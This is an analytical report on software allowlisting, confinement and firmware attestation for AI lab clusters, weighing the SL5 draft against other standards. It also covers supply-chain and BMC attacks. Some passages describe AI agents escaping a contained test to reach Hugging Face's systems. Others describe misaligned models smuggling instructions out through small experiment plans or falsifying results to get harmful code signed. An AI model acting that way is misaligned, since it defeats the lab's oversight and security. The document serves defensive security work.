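Many GPU clusters use Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU. In July 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2025-23266, that allowed a malicious container to take over its node. When the toolkit prepared a container, it started a helper program on the node with administrator rights. The helper accepted settings from the container image, including one that makes Linux load a chosen library before a program starts. An attacker could put a malicious library in the image and name it in that setting, and the node would run it with those rights. Wiz demonstrated the attack with three lines of build instructions.

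Until Nvidia fixed the flaw, any node that ran strangers' containers relied on a boundary that a three-line file could break. Two of the measures described above would have reduced the danger even before anyone knew about the flaw. Admission control would have rejected the image unless the attacker could get it built and signed. If each job had run in its own virtual machine, the attacker would have taken over that machine but would still have had to break the hypervisor to reach other jobs.

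In July 2026, AI agents reached Hugging Face's systems during a test that OpenAI had meant to contain. A list of approved programs would have been awkward to use in that test, because testing what agents can do with code requires letting them write and run it. The incident suggests that labs should test their boundaries against their own most capable models, because boundaries that have always contained careless researchers may not contain an agent that searches for a way out.

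Labs also need to patch flaws in a boundary quickly. Guo and Tomlinson report that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018. But a training run can last weeks, and NIST acknowledged in the overlay draft that long jobs can outlast the deadline for installing a patch. A lab then has to choose between interrupting an expensive run and leaving a known flaw in the boundary unpatched.

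These failures mean that a lab shouldn't put valuable weights on the same machine as unreviewed code and expect a container to keep the two apart. They don't show that confinement is worse than approval, which also failed in the Bit9 and SolarWinds attacks.

### The SL5 Task Force's proposal

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit organisation, founded in March 2025, that wants frontier AI developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 of its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, dates from March 2026 and is meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

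Under the draft, a lab does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections, called the SL5 Network. Weight Enclaves are isolated areas within that network for the protected models and for every system that reads their weights directly. This includes training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The rules for software depend on where it runs:

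- Inside a Weight Enclave, only code that the lab has tested and signed may run. Nobody may write code interactively there. The signing rule extends to code on the accelerators.
- In confined environments outside the enclaves, code may run without full human review. These are physical or virtual machines with limited privileges, and the main intended use is for experiments that AI models write and carry out.
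- Elsewhere on the SL5 Network, labs apply the principles of default-deny but may weigh security against speed.

A hardware device caps the data leaving each enclave. Because the cap is physical, it holds even if an attacker secretly controls the software inside. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping legitimate traffic small, for example by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave, or by doing data-heavy work inside the enclave.

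Suppose a protected model, running on signed software inside the enclave, writes a plan for training small models faster. The plan is perhaps 20 kilobytes, so it crosses the boundary in a fraction of a second even at 1 Mbit/s. Outside, a less capable model turns the plan into code, and a confined virtual machine runs the code without waiting for full human review. If the method works and researchers want to use it on the protected model, the code must be tested and signed before it enters the enclave.

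Combining the two methods makes sense because each limits the damage when the other fails. If experimental code escapes from its virtual machine, it reaches a network with no internet connection and still has to break into an enclave. If malicious code gets through testing and signing, it can read the weights but can only send them out slowly. An attacker would normally have to defeat several defences, although a flaw in shared hardware or firmware could weaken more than one at once.

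The division works best for experiments that don't need the protected weights, but many experiments do need them. A researcher who wants to fine-tune the newest model, or find out why it gave a strange answer, has to work inside the enclave, where every script must be tested and signed. The draft offers no intermediate set of rules for such work. A later section covers how the ban on interactive coding would affect the pace of research.

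Letting unreviewed experiments guide changes to reviewed code also creates a subtler risk. If a malicious program falsifies its results, researchers may conclude that a harmful change is an improvement and submit it for signing themselves. The reviewers would then see a plausible change from a trusted colleague, with good test results. A lab could reduce this risk by repeating important experiments with reviewed code.

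Thiergart and colleagues leave several problems open. They give no figure for the bandwidth cap, and they assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs the lab needs. They also require each enclave to stay within one facility and forbid direct network links between enclaves, so transfers too large for the cap have to travel on encrypted disks. But companies increasingly want to train one model at several sites. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects data centres with dedicated fibre for this purpose. The SL5 authors raise the possibility of carrying training updates between sites by disk once a day, but call it speculative.

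The draft classes misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out, as a kind of insider threat. It has no measures specifically against them yet, though it says that much of the defence against foreign states would probably help. The experiment plans would be a natural route for such a model, because a 20-kilobyte plan, though too small to contain the weights, can carry instructions to a model or a person outside. Confinement helps because code written from a bad plan still runs with limited privileges.

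### What other documents ask for

Security documents for AI clusters differ on how much control a lab needs over which programs run. RAND calls for an allowlist at SL4, especially in sandboxes, while the SL5 draft allows unreviewed code to run in its confined environments. The two may be describing different kinds of sandbox. A sandbox for opening untrusted files on an employee's laptop needs only a few programs, while a research sandbox needs many.

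RAND has also developed an SL3 standard, which Jair Aguirre was due to present at NIST's July 2026 workshop. The same programme listed a talk by Thiergart that described SL5 as "a new Overlay".

The European standards body ETSI has published TS 104 033, a specification for platforms that host AI applications. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the specification includes secure boot, a ban on remote access to root accounts, and isolation between users of a shared accelerator. The article mentions no allowlist of programs. Secure boot checks only the software that loads when the machine starts, so an intruder could still run a new program later.

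Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST, published in July 2026, recommends hardware roots of trust, which are tamper-resistant components that check software as a machine starts. It also recommends confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine while a program uses it, and zero trust, under which every user, device and application must keep proving its identity. The draft does not list executable allowlisting among its measures. Zero trust is similar in that it requires applications to identify themselves, but an application's identity doesn't show which code is running unless something links the two, as Borg's certificates do.

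| Document | Control over which programs run | Confinement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2024 report, at SL4 | Strict allowlist; SLSA Level 3 for all software | Sandboxes, with an allowlist inside | Published report |
| NIST's HPC overlay | Operators may exempt users' own code | Separate zones, limited rights, separation of projects | Draft May 2025, final May 2026 |
| SL5 draft | Only tested, signed code in Weight Enclaves | Confined machines for unreviewed experiments; hardware cap on outgoing data | Version 0.1, March 2026 |
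| ETSI TS 104 033, as Help Net Security describes it | Secure boot | Isolation between users of an accelerator | Published specification |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Hardware checks at start-up | Confidential computing; rate-limited gateways at some sites | Draft, July 2026 |

NIST's HPC overlay suggests that operators may relax CM-7(5), and the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes it stricter, but both let users run new code only where it can't reach the most sensitive systems. On a supercomputer, those systems are the management and storage zones. An AI lab also has to include the nodes that hold its weights, which on a supercomputer would belong to the computing zone, where users run whatever code they like.

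A lab that isn't ready to build an isolated network could still adopt this division. It could put its best models on nodes that run only signed containers, cap the data leaving those nodes, and leave the other nodes open to experiments on smaller models. This would be far weaker than SL5 and probably wouldn't stop an intelligence agency, but it would keep most unreviewed code away from those best models' weights.

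The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) concludes that the most widely used security standards were not written for AI training. It recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adapting them through overlays. Those controls include CM-7(5), so a lab that followed the advice would start from default-deny and have to justify any exemption for research code. Guo and Tomlinson intend their draft to lay the groundwork for NIST's future guidelines, but as the draft stands, an AI data centre could adopt every measure it recommends and still let any program run once a node has started.

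## Does an allowlist still bind when approved programs run other code?

When a researcher starts a training run, Linux usually launches Python. The allowlist checks Python's digest and lets it start. Python then opens the training script, which Linux treats as an ordinary text file, and runs whatever code the script contains.

Critics of allowlisting conclude that a lab that approves Python has approved anything anyone can write in Python. An intruder can copy a checkpoint with a twenty-line script and no new program, so every digest check on the node still passes. Defenders reply that conventional tools make the check in the wrong place. Scripts and libraries are files that can be checked too, and NIST mentions both in its discussion of CM-7(5). The SL5 draft depends on the defenders being right, because its rule that only tested, signed code may run in a Weight Enclave can't keep out unsigned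 scripts if only the Python interpreter is checked.

Unapproved code can enter an approved process in four main ways. Python can read it from a script, import it from a package installed during the job, execute it while loading a model file, or have a compiler generate it. A lab can take measures against each, but some are much more burdensome than others.

### Scripts and notebooks

If a user runs a script directly, Linux checks the script's file as it would any program. If the user starts the interpreter and names the script as its input, Linux checks the interpreter but treats the script as an ordinary file being opened. Some tools, such as fapolicyd, also monitor opened files, but they can only infer from a file's type whether Python will run it or read it as data.

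Since version 6.14, released in 2025, Linux has let interpreters check whether a script is allowed to run before running it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check*, the interpreter opens the script and passes it to the kernel with a flag called AT_EXECVE_CHECK. The kernel applies its usual rules for starting a program and returns whether they allow the file, without starting it. The interpreter passes the opened file instead of its name, so nobody can substitute another script between the check and the run.

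Two settings determine what the interpreter does with the answer. An administrator or a container runtime can lock them for a process:

- SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE makes the interpreter refuse any script that fails the check.
- SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE makes it refuse commands that someone types or passes on the command line.

With both settings off, the interpreter still performs the check but does not act on the result. Administrators can use this as an audit mode to log what enforcement would break. Restricting only files suits a login server, where trusted people type commands but might run a stray script by accident. With both settings on, a service can run only trusted scripts.

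The developers also connected the check to IMA, as the *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst* records. A lab that already requires IMA signatures on compiled programs could therefore require them on scripts too.

All this depends on the interpreter, because Linux can't force Python to check whether a script is allowed or to refuse to run one that isn't. This weakness is limited, since an intruder who brings a different interpreter still has to get it past the ordinary allowlist, but the lab's approved interpreters do need to make the check. The Linux kernel documentation gives Python on a server as an example of an interpreter that should, because Python scripts can make any system call and open any file. A lab shouldn't assume that its copy of Python already does. It could build its own version. Python 3.8 and later open imported modules through a replaceable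 function, which is a natural place to add the check. The lab would then have to maintain the modified interpreter, and either modify Bash and Perl in the same way or remove them from the node.

Even a modified Python checks only files, and Python code doesn't have to be in a file. An approved script can take text from a database or a network connection and run it as code, and some legitimate programs do. Notebooks also work this way: a researcher types a few lines into a browser, and a server passes them to a Python process that is already running. Notebook software that followed a ban on interactive commands would be useless. A lab therefore has to either keep notebooks away from protected weights, as in the SL5 draft, or accept unreviewed code near those weights.

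For jobs that don't need a notebook, the simplest arrangement is a read-only image that holds the interpreter, packages and scripts, with a rule that Python may run only files from that image. Every edit then requires a new build. A lab could shorten the wait by keeping the packages in the image and signing the researcher's own scripts separately, which takes seconds.

A check on scripts is only as strict as the process for signing them. If the signing service accepts whatever a logged-in researcher submits, an intruder with that researcher's account can get scripts signed too. The signature still records which account submitted the script, which helps an investigation, but nobody has approved the contents. Strict signing brings back the review that researchers wanted to avoid.

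### Packages installed during a job

Installing a package can add hundreds of files to a running job, and Python starts executing them when the script imports the package. As described above for containers, operators can counter this by building packages into the image or by using an internal mirror with required digests. Someone then has to decide which releases to admit, and two attacks show how much depends on that decision.

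In December 2022, installing a nightly build of PyTorch (a test version released every day) also installed torchtriton, a package containing the GPU code compiler Triton, which PyTorch's developers kept on their own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site that supplies most Python software. Python's installer, pip, gave PyPI's copy precedence, so Linux users who installed a nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package.

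The malicious package contained a compiled program that ran when a user's code imported Triton. PyTorch reported on 31 December that the program collected environment variables, which often contain passwords, along with SSH keys and the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder. It sent them out in encrypted DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up internet addresses. The program skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, so it couldn't have taken a large model's weights, but a stolen SSH key might have given the attacker access to the machine that held them.

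PyTorch's developers learned of the attack on the afternoon of 30 December. They withdrew the affected nightly builds, renamed their own package and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. They also published the malicious program's digest, which let companies search their machines for it. The stable releases had never depended on the package. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data.

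Two years later, an attack on Ultralytics, a popular Python library for image recognition, went through the project's real build process. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, attackers released four malicious versions that installed XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency. These versions were available for more than 12 hours, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024).

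The Ultralytics project built its releases with GitHub Actions, an automated build service. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attackers had tampered with the cache that the build reused, which is the kind of attack SLSA's Build L3 is meant to prevent. The service then published the result with a genuine record of where it came from. Users still noticed problems, and *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) describes reports that version 8.3.41 on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub and that processors were running at 100%.

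The attackers released the later versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, with an unrevoked PyPI access token, which may have been left over from before the project switched to short-lived credentials. These versions had no build record and matched nothing in the source repository.

| Control | torchtriton | Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest list for compiled programs on the node | Blocks the malicious program, unless the tool approves whatever pip installs | Probably blocks the miner, but not the Python code that installs it | The same |
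| Required digest for each package | Rejects it, unless someone approved that day's update | Rejects them, unless someone approved the upgrade | The same |
| Signature rule that requires a build record from the project | Rejects it, but PyPI had no such records in 2022 | Accepts them | Rejects them |
| Mirror that copies PyPI immediately | Passes it on | Passes them on | Passes them on |
| Mirror that waits seven days | Stops it | Stops them | Stops them |

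A conventional allowlist could have blocked both attacks, because each started a separate compiled program. But the attackers didn't need one. Code that steals SSH keys is easy to write in Python, and an allowlist that doesn't check Python files would have missed it.

The signature rule would have stopped half of the compromised Ultralytics releases, and only if something had checked the signature records. In December 2024, PyPI was still waiting for installation tools to start using those records. A lab could configure its package mirror to check them.

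The waiting period works best in both cases, though it would have caused trouble for the people torchtriton hit, who were installing nightly builds. A nightly build is less than a day old when it appears, so researchers who need one will ask for an exemption from a seven-day rule. A lab could allow nightly builds only on machines without protected weights. For everything else, it could combine the waiting period with a required digest and ask engineers to justify any early upgrade.

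### Model files that run code

PyTorch's security policy states that "Pytorch models are programs". A model file in Python's pickle format contains instructions that Python runs when it loads the file. Some instructions create plain values such as numbers. Others import a Python function by name, call it with arguments from the file, and make the result part of the model. PyTorch needs this second kind to rebuild tensors, the arrays that hold the weights, but they can also call a function that executes commands on the machine. All of this happens inside an approved Python process when a user opens the file.

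Attackers do hide code in model files. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who found models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control. It reports that in March 2025, about 45% of repositories there with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies counted differently, but few newer models seem to use the format. The exceptions include models from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular one had 7.2 million downloads a month.

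The most straightforward countermeasure is safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and a description of their layout, with no instructions to execute, and the format has had independent security audits. A lab can use it for its own models from the start. Training checkpoints need a separate safe format for non-tensor data, such as run settings. Downloaded models may need conversion, which sometimes fails. Refusing only pickle files isn't enough, because other formats can also carry code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several, including joblib, HDF5 and TorchScript.

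Labs that can't give up pickle can restrict what it may call. PyTorch's restricted loader (`weights_only=True`) is an allowlist inside Python. It permits only a short list of functions for rebuilding tensors and similar objects. It has been the default since PyTorch 2.6.

The restricted loader also refuses some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, and 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that it would refuse. Users can approve extra functions, but they have to judge for themselves whether those functions are safe. Some libraries switch the restriction off instead, as the language library flair does for a model with over a million downloads. A lab that relies on the default restriction should therefore search its dependencies for code that overrides it.

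The restricted loader has also failed at least twice:

- In April 2025, OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, described a way to execute commands through a model file even with the restriction on. It affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and its severity was 9.3 out of 10. PyTorch's documentation had treated this setting as safe, as the person who reported the flaw pointed out in the original advisory.
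- In January 2026, MITRE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) recorded a flaw in versions before 2.10.0. A malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and perhaps run code. Its severity was 8.8, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks that used it at the time.

PyTorch's developers fixed both flaws, so neither is a reason to return to unrestricted loading. But an outdated PyTorch image with a valid signature would still have one or both flaws, and a lab that freezes its image for a long run may be using an outdated image.

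Kellas and colleagues tried to refuse fewer harmless models by giving each machine-learning library its own list. Their tool reads the library's source code, works out which functions its models need, and permits only those. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, blocked all 84 malicious ones, and added about 2.6% to loading time. Most of the harmless models it refused were for YOLO, the family of image models that Ultralytics maintains. An attacker could still try to do damage with the functions on the list.

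Scanners instead look for suspicious instructions before anyone loads the file. Hugging Face uses one called PickleScan, which wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues. They also found a trick that another scanner, ModelScan, missed every time. Their own scanner, DITTO, follows how the file uses each function it imports. It caught all 92 malicious models in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The result is strong, but they built the test collection themselves and attackers haven't yet had time to adapt.

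A lab that needs outside models could combine these methods. It could open each pickle file once in a virtual machine that has no network connection and holds nothing valuable, convert it to safetensors there, let only the converted file into the cluster, and then delete the virtual machine. Any malicious code in the pickle file would run in that virtual machine rather than on the cluster.

### Code that a compiler writes during the run

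PyTorch normally sends operations to the GPU one at a time. When a researcher adds torch.compile to a model, PyTorch combines these operations into faster code, which it generates the first time the model runs. The table shows the steps in this process, based mainly on *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026).

| Step | What it creates | Would an existing digest list include it? |
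|---|---|---|
| TorchDynamo reads the Python bytecode and extracts the PyTorch operations | A graph of the operations, in memory | There is no file to check |
| TorchInductor optimises the graph and writes source code | Triton code for the GPU and C++ code for the processor | No |
| GCC or Clang compiles the C++ code | A compiled library for the processor | The compiler, yes; the library, no |
| The Triton compiler compiles the Triton code | A GPU kernel | The compiler, yes; the GPU kernel, no |
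| PyTorch and Triton save the results for next time | A cache folder | No |
| Python loads the library, and the GPU driver loads the GPU kernel | Nothing new | The driver, yes; the code it loads, no |

TorchInductor also writes a wrapper that prepares the data and calls the compiled code. By default the wrapper is in Python too, according to *Trident* (2026), so it is another new script. For some operations, TorchInductor skips the compiler and calls a prebuilt library such as Nvidia's cuBLAS, as *PyGraph* (2025) explains. A digest list can include those libraries because they are the same on every machine.

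Under a strict host rule, IMA or IPE can block the new processor library when Python tries to load it, which stops the training job. The rule doesn't stop the GPU kernel, because Linux treats it as data being sent to the driver. A later section covers whether the accelerator can check the GPU kernel.

Supporters of provenance would say that nobody needs to approve compiled code if reviewers have approved the Python source and the compiler, because the code follows from the two. This is a good argument as long as each process compiles its own code and uses it immediately. The cache weakens it, because the code that runs may come from an earlier job.

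PyTorch's *Compile Time Caching Configuration* notes that most of its caches exist only in one process's memory, but that it also stores compiled graphs for later processes to reuse. By default, these graphs go to a folder under /tmp, and a group of machines can share them through a database, according to PyTorch's caching tutorial. Replicate, a company that runs models for customers, has its containers load compiled code when they start and update the cache when they shut down. If nothing checks what goes into the cache, a compromised job could leave altered code for the next one, much as the Ultralytics attackers did with a build cache.

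A lab could turn off the stored caches, but it would then lose a lot of time recompiling after each restart, especially in a long run with frequent hardware failures. An older roadmap, PyTorch's *How To Bring Compile Time Down to Zero*, estimated that caching could cut repeat compilation by over 90%. Suppose a job on 512 nodes takes ten minutes to compile. Each restart would use about 85 node-hours on compilation without a cache, compared with fewer than nine with one if the estimate is right.

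Signing the cache keeps most of the speed gained from caching. PyTorch can pack compilation results into a single bundle that another machine can load. A lab could compile once on a trusted build server, sign the bundle, and have every node check the signature before loading it. The lab would also need to block nodes from writing to the shared cache, or its contents would soon no longer match the signature. The build server would need the same type of GPU as the nodes, because PyTorch can tune code by timing it on the hardware.

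The strictest option is to compile everything ahead of time and include the results in the signed container. TorchInductor supports this and, according to *Flashlight* (2025), can reuse compiled code for inputs of different sizes, so a lab has fewer versions to prepare. This looks practical for an inference service, but a researcher would have to go through the build server after every edit. A lab could let research jobs compile freely with caches that it deletes afterwards, provided the jobs run on machines that don't hold the most valuable weights.

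### A trial that could settle the dispute

Nobody appears to have published a trial of script-level enforcement on a real training workload, so both sides argue mostly from how the mechanisms work. Guo and Tomlinson don't propose any check on scripts for AI data centres. The closest thing to a trial is ADMIN Magazine's *Securing AI model deployments with SELinux*. SELinux is a Linux mechanism that limits what each process may read, change or run. The testers attacked a small image model, ResNet-18, served through a web interface, first with the SELinux limits off and then with them enforced. The attacks included changing the model, stealing files and running unauthorised jobs. Unlike a training workload, though, such a service has a few fixed files, and nobody edits its code during the working day.

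A useful trial would involve a research team of perhaps 50 people running their normal jobs on several hundred GPUs. For the first month, Python would have Linux check every script and module but run them whatever the result, so the lab could count how many legitimate files enforcement would have blocked. The lab would then enforce the check for two months, with signed compiler caches and the restricted loader. It should publish the number of blocked jobs, the hours researchers spent waiting, the change in training speed, and every exemption it granted.

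Meanwhile, testers would try to run a harmless marker program through each of the four routes, starting from an ordinary researcher's account. The exemptions would probably be the most informative result. If the lab had to exempt notebooks, home folders and compiler caches to keep the team working, and the testers could run the marker through those exemptions, the critics would be right about research clusters, regardless of what the mechanism can do in principle. The defenders would have a strong case if refusals fell to a few a week and the marker stayed blocked.

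## Can enforcement reach firmware?

Every check on scripts and packages runs inside the operating system, which starts after the firmware. An intruder who controls the firmware can alter the Linux kernel as it loads and remove those checks. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) demonstrated this kind of attack on Windows 11. The attack bypassed Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of boot software, and loaded a program that patched the Windows kernel so that any user could load any driver.

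Malicious firmware survives both a shutdown and an operating system reinstall, and the baseboard management controller (BMC) keeps running as long as the server has mains power. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes a 2019 demonstration in which malicious BMC firmware stayed on a rented cloud server after one customer left and the next arrived. An AI lab that rents whole servers could inherit such firmware from a previous customer.

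### Verified boot and measured boot

Under verified boot, each stage of start-up checks the signature on the next stage and won't run it if the signature is wrong. The chain has to begin with a root of trust, something an attacker can't rewrite. On Intel servers with Boot Guard, the manufacturer burns the digest of a key into hardware fuses, and the processor uses the digest to check the motherboard's UEFI firmware.

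UEFI then uses Secure Boot to check the software it starts. The firmware-security company Binarly (2025) lists four databases behind Secure Boot. The Platform Key (PK) controls who may change the settings, and the Key Exchange Keys (KEK) authorise changes to the other two databases, db and dbx. The db database is an allowlist of keys and digests, and dbx is a list of forbidden ones that overrides it.

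Most servers arrive with a Microsoft key in db. Microsoft has used this key to sign boot software from many companies, including the first program that most Linux distributions start. An attacker can use any flawed program signed with that key, and Matrosov and Pagani found one that bypasses Secure Boot. A lab can prevent this by replacing the key with its own, so that only boot software it has signed will start. The lab first has to check that its GPUs and network cards don't need the Microsoft key for their boot code.

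Measured boot blocks nothing. Each stage computes the digest of the next one and sends it to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, before running it. The TPM doesn't store the digests separately. It combines each new digest with the value already in one of its registers:

new value = SHA-256(old value followed by the new digest)

The register resets to a fixed value when the server boots, so loading the same software in the same order always gives the same result. A malicious bootloader can add digests, but it can't remove its own, because the firmware recorded that digest before the bootloader ran.

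Verified boot stops unapproved code before it runs, even if the network is down. Measured boot lets the code run but records a measurement of it, which a separate computer can use to decide whether to trust the machine. The two work best together, because the measurements are unreliable if an attacker has replaced the code that takes the first one.

### A GPU server from power-on to its first job

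On a well-equipped server, the two methods fit together as follows:

1. Management controller. When the server receives power, code built into the BMC's chip checks the BMC's bootloader. Some servers have a separate security chip that checks the BMC and motherboard firmware before either starts.
2. Root of trust. The main processor checks the first block of motherboard firmware against the fused key digest and records the block in the TPM.
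3. Motherboard firmware. UEFI initialises the hardware and records the boot code it loads from the GPUs and network cards. It then checks the bootloader's signature and records its digest.
4. Bootloader. The bootloader checks and records the operating-system kernel and the boot settings, which include the root digest of the read-only node image.
5. Operating system. Linux starts, and an agent on the node contacts the verifier, a server that the lab runs elsewhere.
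6. Quote. The verifier sends a random number. The TPM returns a quote, which contains the register values and the random number, signed with a key that never leaves the TPM. The agent adds a log of the individual digests.
7. Decision. The verifier checks the signature, recalculates the register values from the log and compares each digest with the lab's reference values. If they match, the scheduler can send the node work, and a key server can release the key to encrypted weights. If they don't, the node stays in quarantine.

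The random number stops an intruder from replaying a quote taken before the break-in. The lab also has to record the identity of each server's TPM on delivery, or a compromised server could forward a healthy server's quote as its own.

The reference values are effectively a firmware allowlist for the whole fleet. They are stored on the verifier, so an intruder with root access to a node can't edit them, and a change to them applies to every server at its next check. The verifier can withhold work and keys from a server with unapproved firmware, but it can't stop that firmware from running.

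An attestation quote describes how the server started, which may have been weeks ago during a training run. If an attacker exploits a flaw in firmware that is already running, the next quote will still look normal. Restarting nodes between jobs shortens the time since startup, but a quote still won't reveal an exploit that happens during a job.

### Which devices can attest

The TPM's quote covers the motherboard firmware and the boot code that other devices supply to it. It normally leaves out the firmware that runs inside the BMC, the GPUs and the other devices. To check that firmware, a server can use an industry standard called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) to request a device's certificate and a signed measurement of its firmware. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into their products, can supply such measurements. It has to be designed into the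 chip, so it doesn't help with servers a lab already owns.

Support varies by model. The table shows roughly what a lab can expect from recent hardware.

| Device | What malicious firmware could do | Can it attest? |
|---|---|---|
| Motherboard | Alter the operating system as it loads | Yes, through the TPM |
| Management controller | Replace motherboard firmware, change boot settings, restart the server | Some can, often through a separate security chip |
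| GPUs | Read weights, corrupt results | Nvidia's data-centre models from the H100 onwards, through SPDM and Nvidia's verification service |
| Switch chips between GPUs | Read or alter traffic between GPUs | Some recent Nvidia models, through the same service |
| Network cards | Copy traffic, read the node's memory | Some recent models, through SPDM |
| Storage drives and controllers | Return altered data, keep deleted files | Some recent models, through SPDM |
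| Power supplies, fan controllers, small logic chips | Shut down or damage the server | Usually not |

If a device can't attest to its firmware, administrators usually have only the version number it reports. This helps them find out-of-date firmware, but malicious firmware can report any number. A lab can ask for attestation when it buys new servers. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets firmware rules for accelerators, which the next section covers, and leaves boot checks on other components to existing US government rules.

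### The AMI login flaw

AMI supplies its MegaRAC BMC software to many server manufacturers, and SecurityWeek reported that it is in millions of devices, including some made by Nvidia, Dell and Lenovo. In March 2025, Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC that let an attacker log in as an administrator without a password. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on machines including HPE's Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server.

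In June 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, and NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for fixing it, three weeks after the listing. The listing shows that attackers target BMCs, but CISA's notice didn't describe the attacks, so it is unclear from the listing whether the attackers installed malicious firmware.

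The attackers bypassed the login rather than a signature check. Eclypsium says they could then have tampered with firmware, which a signature check would have stopped on some servers but not others. Some of the other attacks it lists need no new firmware. For example, an attacker who controls one BMC could send commands to others on the same network and force every server to restart repeatedly.

Confinement would have helped more than an allowlist here. A lab can put BMCs on a separate management network that only a few administrators can reach. It also has to restrict the internal connection between each server and its own BMC, because Eclypsium found that an attacker could exploit the flaw through that connection too. Otherwise a malicious job that escapes its container could take over the server's BMC and spread to neighbouring BMCs.

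Many operators haven't even kept their BMCs off the internet. Network World's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (2026) reported in July that researchers had found more than 36,000 exposed controllers with an older flaw. A well-run lab probably has no such exposed controllers, but its management network may still contain vulnerable BMCs. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in data-centre BMC firmware and built nine working exploits.

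### A signature check that verified the wrong data

Supermicro's BMCs check a signature before installing new firmware, but researchers repeatedly got around the check. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) traces the problem to the check's design. The uploaded file contained a table listing which parts of the firmware the signature covered, and the BMC relied on that table without checking it properly. An attacker who already had administrator access could therefore install altered firmware that still carried a genuine Supermicro signature.

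NVIDIA's researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. Ivanov and his colleagues at Binarly bypassed that fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. They then bypassed the next round of fixes. Ivanov (2026) concluded in *Have you patched?* that the third round, released in January 2026, worked.

One of the affected motherboards was supposed to have a hardware root of trust, but this checked only the BMC's bootloader at start-up. The rest of the BMC's software, including its Linux kernel, started unchecked, so the altered version still ran. A lab that asks a supplier whether its servers have a root of trust should also ask which parts of the firmware the root of trust checks.

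The practical damage is uncertain. Supermicro's official record of one of the later flaws includes a January 2026 CISA assessment that listed no known exploitation. Binarly and Eclypsium sell tools for finding firmware problems, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the flaws are well documented and Supermicro confirmed them.

Measured boot could have caught the altered firmware if a separate chip had measured the BMC's whole software image. The file's signature was genuine, but its contents would not have matched the lab's reference digest. This is a reason to compare digests even when every component has a signature check.

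### Keys that nobody should have trusted

In a problem known as PKfail, the signature check worked correctly but relied on a test key. Firmware suppliers give manufacturers sample Platform Keys for testing, and some manufacturers shipped products without replacing them. Some of these keys had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that UEFI had no automatic safeguard against this. Anyone with the private half of such a key could approve malicious boot software, and at least one private half had leaked in 2023.

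Matrosov and Pagani put the share of affected firmware at around 10%. Affected products included Fujitsu's data-centre servers and some from Supermicro, which said its latest versions fixed the problem. By May 2025, they had found no affected devices among that year's releases. But they also found a test key in the start-up checks of some Supermicro BMCs, and the company had not removed it. Supermicro argued that the key had never leaked and that it protected the key as carefully as its production keys. Matrosov and Pagani accepted only the first claim.

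AMD made a similar mistake with microcode, the low-level instructions inside its processors. Google researchers found that AMD had used an example key from a NIST publication in its signature check, so they could create microcode updates that the processors accepted as genuine.

A lab can miss a bad key even if it uses measured boot. If engineers take their reference values from a newly delivered server that contains a test key, every other server with that key will match those values. The verifier would still detect a bootloader with an unfamiliar digest, but someone has to examine the keys before approving them. The CERT Coordination Center notes that many UEFI versions don't allow remote audits of the key database, so engineers may have to inspect sample machines directly.

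### Keeping 200,000 values current

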